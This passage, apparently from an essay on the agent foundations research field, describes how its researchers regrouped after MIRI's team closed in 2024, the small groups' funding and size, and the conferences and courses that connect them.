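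Complexity theory gives a rough standard of comparison, since Karp was already applying Cook's theorem to other problems a year after its publication.

Researchers have built on some results in agent foundations quickly. Eisenstat published condensation in 2025, and other researchers had connected it to natural latents by March 2026. Extensions of the 2025 world-model theorem also appeared within about a year. Other work took longer, with three years between Garrabrant's paper on finite factored sets and its successor, and nearly six between the founding posts on infra-Bayesianism and a working agent.

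The larger difference is that the quick follow-ups in agent foundations stayed close to the original question. Karp's problems, by contrast, came from areas as different as graph theory and scheduling, so people who had never worked on logic had a reason to care about a theorem in logic.

Cook's theorem was exceptionally fruitful, so few results in any field would compare well with it. Logical induction is the nearest equivalent in agent foundations. In the ten years since its publication, it has influenced Appel and Kosoy's forecasting algorithm, Ngo's proposal for coalitions of agents and much of Demski's thinking. MIRI published it before the programs separated, and none of them has yet produced a result that the others use as widely.

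## Where the researchers went and how they meet

A result passes from one program to another only if people in the second program learn it and can judge its quality. Most sciences rely on university departments, textbooks and journals for this. Agent foundations has mostly worked without them, and in 2024 its oldest team also lost its employer.

### After MIRI

In June 2024, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding and MIRI as its legal sponsor, but decided that parting ways made the most sense.

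Demski had been out of work for a little over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). MIRI's decision, and then the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. He opened a Patreon account so readers could pay him monthly, but didn't expect it to become his main income. Grants and donations have since covered his work for 2025 and 2026, and in January 2026 he began raising money for 2027, according to *Understanding Trust: Project Update*. He still studies trust between agents, but now puts most of his hope in condensation.

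Eisenstat, who invented condensation, seems to have kept a connection with MIRI. In May 2026, MIRI's *Team* page still listed him under "Research", along with Benya Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda. It no longer listed Garrabrant or Demski. The page doesn't show how much of Eisenstat's work MIRI pays for, and it may be out of date. MIRI's biography of him, *Sam Eisenstat*, describes research on logical uncertainty and decision theory but doesn't mention condensation.

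Garrabrant became independent, and published the work on factored space models in the same year.

Some supporters wanted a new shared institute for the former team. They set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received little money, and the researchers kept applying for grants separately. The supporters also discussed whether the team should settle on a shared agenda. One had hoped it would, but another thought any common direction should come out of exploration, and the first largely agreed. That approach is reasonable when people don't yet know what will work, but it means a new institute might have supported several lines of work without combining them.

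The closure directly affected only some of the programs, mainly the work of Garrabrant and Demski, which lost its base. Kosoy and Wentworth were already running their programs outside the team, and Critch's sequence on boundaries had ended.

### Small groups with separate budgets

Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which works on the learning-theoretic agenda. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit concerned mainly with AI policy, pays her salary and provides some administrative help, but CORAL's research is now largely separate from ALTER's (ALTER 2026). CORAL has funding until about the end of 2027 from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

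Kosoy asked for donations in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* to hire a third researcher to work with her and Appel, but raised nothing. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. Its funders included MIRI, which gave its grant to Kosoy personally.

CORAL's current topics go well beyond infra-Bayesianism. One is how learners can take advantage of a world built from reusable parts, which might explain why deep learning works so well. Another is "metacognitive agents", a theory of agents that reason about their own thinking. Kosoy hopes it will cover irreversible mistakes and logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is also the main subject in Eisenstat's biography. The third topic is how several agents learn about one another.

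Dovetail, which Alex Altair runs with Alfred Harwood, grew out of a project at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers join a researcher's project. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair describes the fellowship as a second trial of the same format. This time he paid participants, attracted applicants more committed to agent foundations, and could let them stay twice as long. By April 2026 Dovetail had funding from ARIA. A notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised a paid ten-week fellowship for strong mathematicians, with or without experience in AI safety.

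Dovetail's researchers have worked on natural latents, world models and the agent structure problem. These topics are less varied than they first appear, because all three are close to Wentworth's interests.

Wentworth himself works mainly with Lorell. Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems group is unusual among these groups in having a base at a university.

New groups also continue to form around older ideas. Dellago, who helped organise a 2026 conference on agent foundations, is starting AIXI Labs to study AIXI and the mathematics behind it. The group wants to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI would be dangerous and to build prototypes of safeguards grounded in theory.

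ARIA funds both CORAL and Dovetail, the clearest case of a common funder. This gives the two groups some reason to explain their work in similar terms, but a funder can support both without anyone having to decide whether one group's theorems are useful to the other.

### How many people there are

The 2025 Shallow Review estimates how many people work full time on each research agenda in technical AI safety. It lists the work described here as several separate agendas.

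| Entry | Papers and posts listed | Full-time researchers | People named include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | No estimate | Demski, Altair, Eisenstat |
| Natural abstractions | 10 | 1–10 | Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 | Kosoy, Appel, Gergely Szűcs |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 | Demski |
| High-actuation spaces | 7 | 1–10 | Sahil, Steve Petersen |

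The estimates are too rough to give a reliable total, and some people are counted twice, but the upper limits for natural abstractions, the learning-theoretic agenda and tiling add up to only 23 people. The same review estimates 50 to 100 people for sparse coding, a single method of interpreting neural networks.

Having so few researchers makes it hard to judge work independently. If three people work full time on the learning-theoretic agenda, almost everyone who could quickly check a difficult infra-Bayesian proof is either its author or a close colleague. An outside expert in learning theory can check the proof, but is less likely to have an opinion on whether it helps explain embedded agents.

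The review has no separate entries for factored sets, selection theorems or boundaries. The people who worked on boundaries have moved furthest from the rest. The review lists Critch under tools for aligning multiple AI systems, and Zarncke under an agenda of AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected ideas in alignment. Both entries are outside the review's theory section.

The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, listed the research program under Altair's own name, as "Altair agent foundations". Altair commented that he was now calling the work "Dovetail research" but hadn't yet announced the name.

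### Conferences

The largest regular gathering is ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. The first one began in late August 2024, two months after the team left MIRI. Its organiser, also called Iliad, announced Garrabrant, Wentworth and Kosoy as speakers (Iliad, 2024). Those three had founded four of the five programs, since Wentworth started two. The speaker list also included Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the first of DeepMind's two theorems on world models.

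The ILIAD conference covers agent foundations alongside other subjects, including singular learning theory and computational mechanics, which studies the structure of optimal prediction. Attendance has grown from more than 100 people to a planned 150 to 200 for the August 2026 meeting, according to Iliad (2026). Participants propose and lead the sessions, so it is easy to present an unfinished idea, but a specialist in natural latents can skip the sessions on credal sets.

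The conferences have also begun to give the field a place to publish. The 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY, had proceedings, and Iliad put the submissions on OpenReview, a peer-review website. Demski has written a paper for the series in each of its first two years. A venue like this could encourage common standards because its reviewers would have to compare work from different programs, but it is too new to show whether they agree.

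A smaller series at Carnegie Mellon University is more closely related to agent foundations. Its third meeting, in March 2026, was a five-day event for about 35 people. Iliad announced topics including learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction and decision theory. Together these cover the main interests of Kosoy, Wentworth, Garrabrant and Demski, and the group is small enough that most people can talk to everyone else. At the 2025 conference at the same university, Demski first felt that his colleagues' ideas were converging.

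### What students learn

Kuhn thought scientists absorb a paradigm by working through the same solved problems as everyone else in their field. In agent foundations, the problems a newcomer is given depend heavily on the teacher.

Mentorship schemes usually pair a student with one researcher, and therefore with one research program. Kosoy's *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* come from teaching her students in the winter 2024 cohort of MATS, which pairs trainees with alignment researchers. The lectures complement a reading list on the same agenda. They do not cover the whole agenda, since they leave out metacognitive agents and infra-Bayesian physicalism.

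The first infra-Bayesian agent came out of another such scheme, SPAR. Aryal and colleagues include 14 students and researchers who contributed equally, and their mentor, Paul Rapoport. Thirteen of them belonged to different universities or colleges, from Buenos Aires to Stuttgart, and one of the 14 was independent. SPAR and the organisation Kairos provided all the funding and practical support. The project shows that people who don't share a department can learn enough of a difficult theory to write working code, though the work didn't require them to learn another research program's mathematics.

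Before supervising the infra-Bayesian project, Rapoport worked on tiling with Demski, whose project he had joined through AI Safety Camp. Because these programs are so small, a few more people trained in more than one of them could do a lot to connect them.

Survey courses cover more topics in less depth. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7*, part of an alignment course, puts *Embedded Agency*, logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets on a single reading list, with selection theorems as optional reading. The required material takes two hours and 50 minutes, which is enough time to learn what each program is for but not how to prove anything with it.

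The most thorough attempt at a common curriculum is the Iliad Intensive, a month-long, full-time course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. About 20 people helped write the materials for its first cohort, in April 2026. Most modules take a day and include exercises.

According to the summaries that Iliad (2026) released, one day covers both natural latents and condensation, as part of a group of modules on abstractions and interpretability. The day called "Agent Foundations" is in a different group, on agency, and covers coherence arguments, Löb's theorem, tiling, logical induction, updateless decision theory and the thermodynamics of optimisation. Other days cover AIXI and world models. The summaries don't mention infra-Bayesianism, factored sets or boundaries.

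Most of the day on agent foundations therefore teaches ideas older than the five programs. Students will learn about the problems that MIRI worked on before 2018 and one newer cluster of theories about concepts. This gives them a common background, but the programs inherited most of it rather than building it together.

Even the inherited part is open to dispute. The course materials present the standard coherence argument for utility functions. One reader praised the course but was surprised to see this version of the argument, which he thought earlier criticism had mostly defeated. He pointed out that Kosoy had called it a "weak man", a feeble version that doesn't represent the best case for the argument. People seldom argue about whether an introductory example is valid in a field with an established paradigm.

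AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* brought students to a village near Prague for a month in spring 2026, with accommodation and meals paid for. The mentors included Demski; Rapoport; Ramana Kumar, who has formalised some of Garrabrant's results for computer checking; and Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI. Students could meet people from several programs within days. But the seminar relied on students tutoring one another and concentrated on finding new ways to frame the alignment problem. AFFINE calls the field pre-paradigmatic and thinks its basic concepts are still inadequate, so it had little reason to train people in any existing formalism.

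### More contact or less?

The researchers who left MIRI gave up a shared workplace and a steady salary. Raising money separately takes time, as Demski's experience shows, and each person who does it needs a project that makes sense to a funder on its own. This favours distinct agendas with distinct names.

Working at MIRI had not always encouraged contact with outsiders. Demski wrote in 2024 that secretive research there had left him feeling burned out. He thought secrecy slowed research considerably because it removed the feedback that public work receives. He planned to publish more and open some of his research calls to the public. The weekly meetings from his 2025 project have continued, and others can ask to join.

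People from different programs now also have more occasions to meet. ILIAD was already taking applications, with a deadline of June 30, 2024, when the team left MIRI, so the closure doesn't explain the change. The conferences would probably have brought Garrabrant, Kosoy and Wentworth together anyway. But the former MIRI researchers may have needed such events more after the closure, because they had lost the place where they used to see one another.

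Contact between the programs seems to have increased since 2024, while daily contact within the old MIRI team has probably fallen. So far the clearest benefit has gone to Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat, who already knew each other. There is no equally good example of a conference leading Kosoy's group and Wentworth's to work on a common theorem.

Much now depends on Iliad, which organises both conference series and the Intensive. It describes itself as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, and it expanded quickly in 2026. Iliad and another organisation, Principles of Intelligence, ran a three-month summer fellowship of individually mentored research. Iliad also announced further courses for the autumn. It then opened three more fellowship cohorts, to begin before the end of the year (Iliad, 2026). The fellowships' subjects have included causality and abstractions,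 but also computational mechanics and the geometry of neural networks, so many of the new researchers may end up outside agent foundations.

AFFINE has returned to its original aim of giving the field a home. Manifund's *AFFINE event prep* describes plans for a second seminar in January, a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that would create and support several research organisations.
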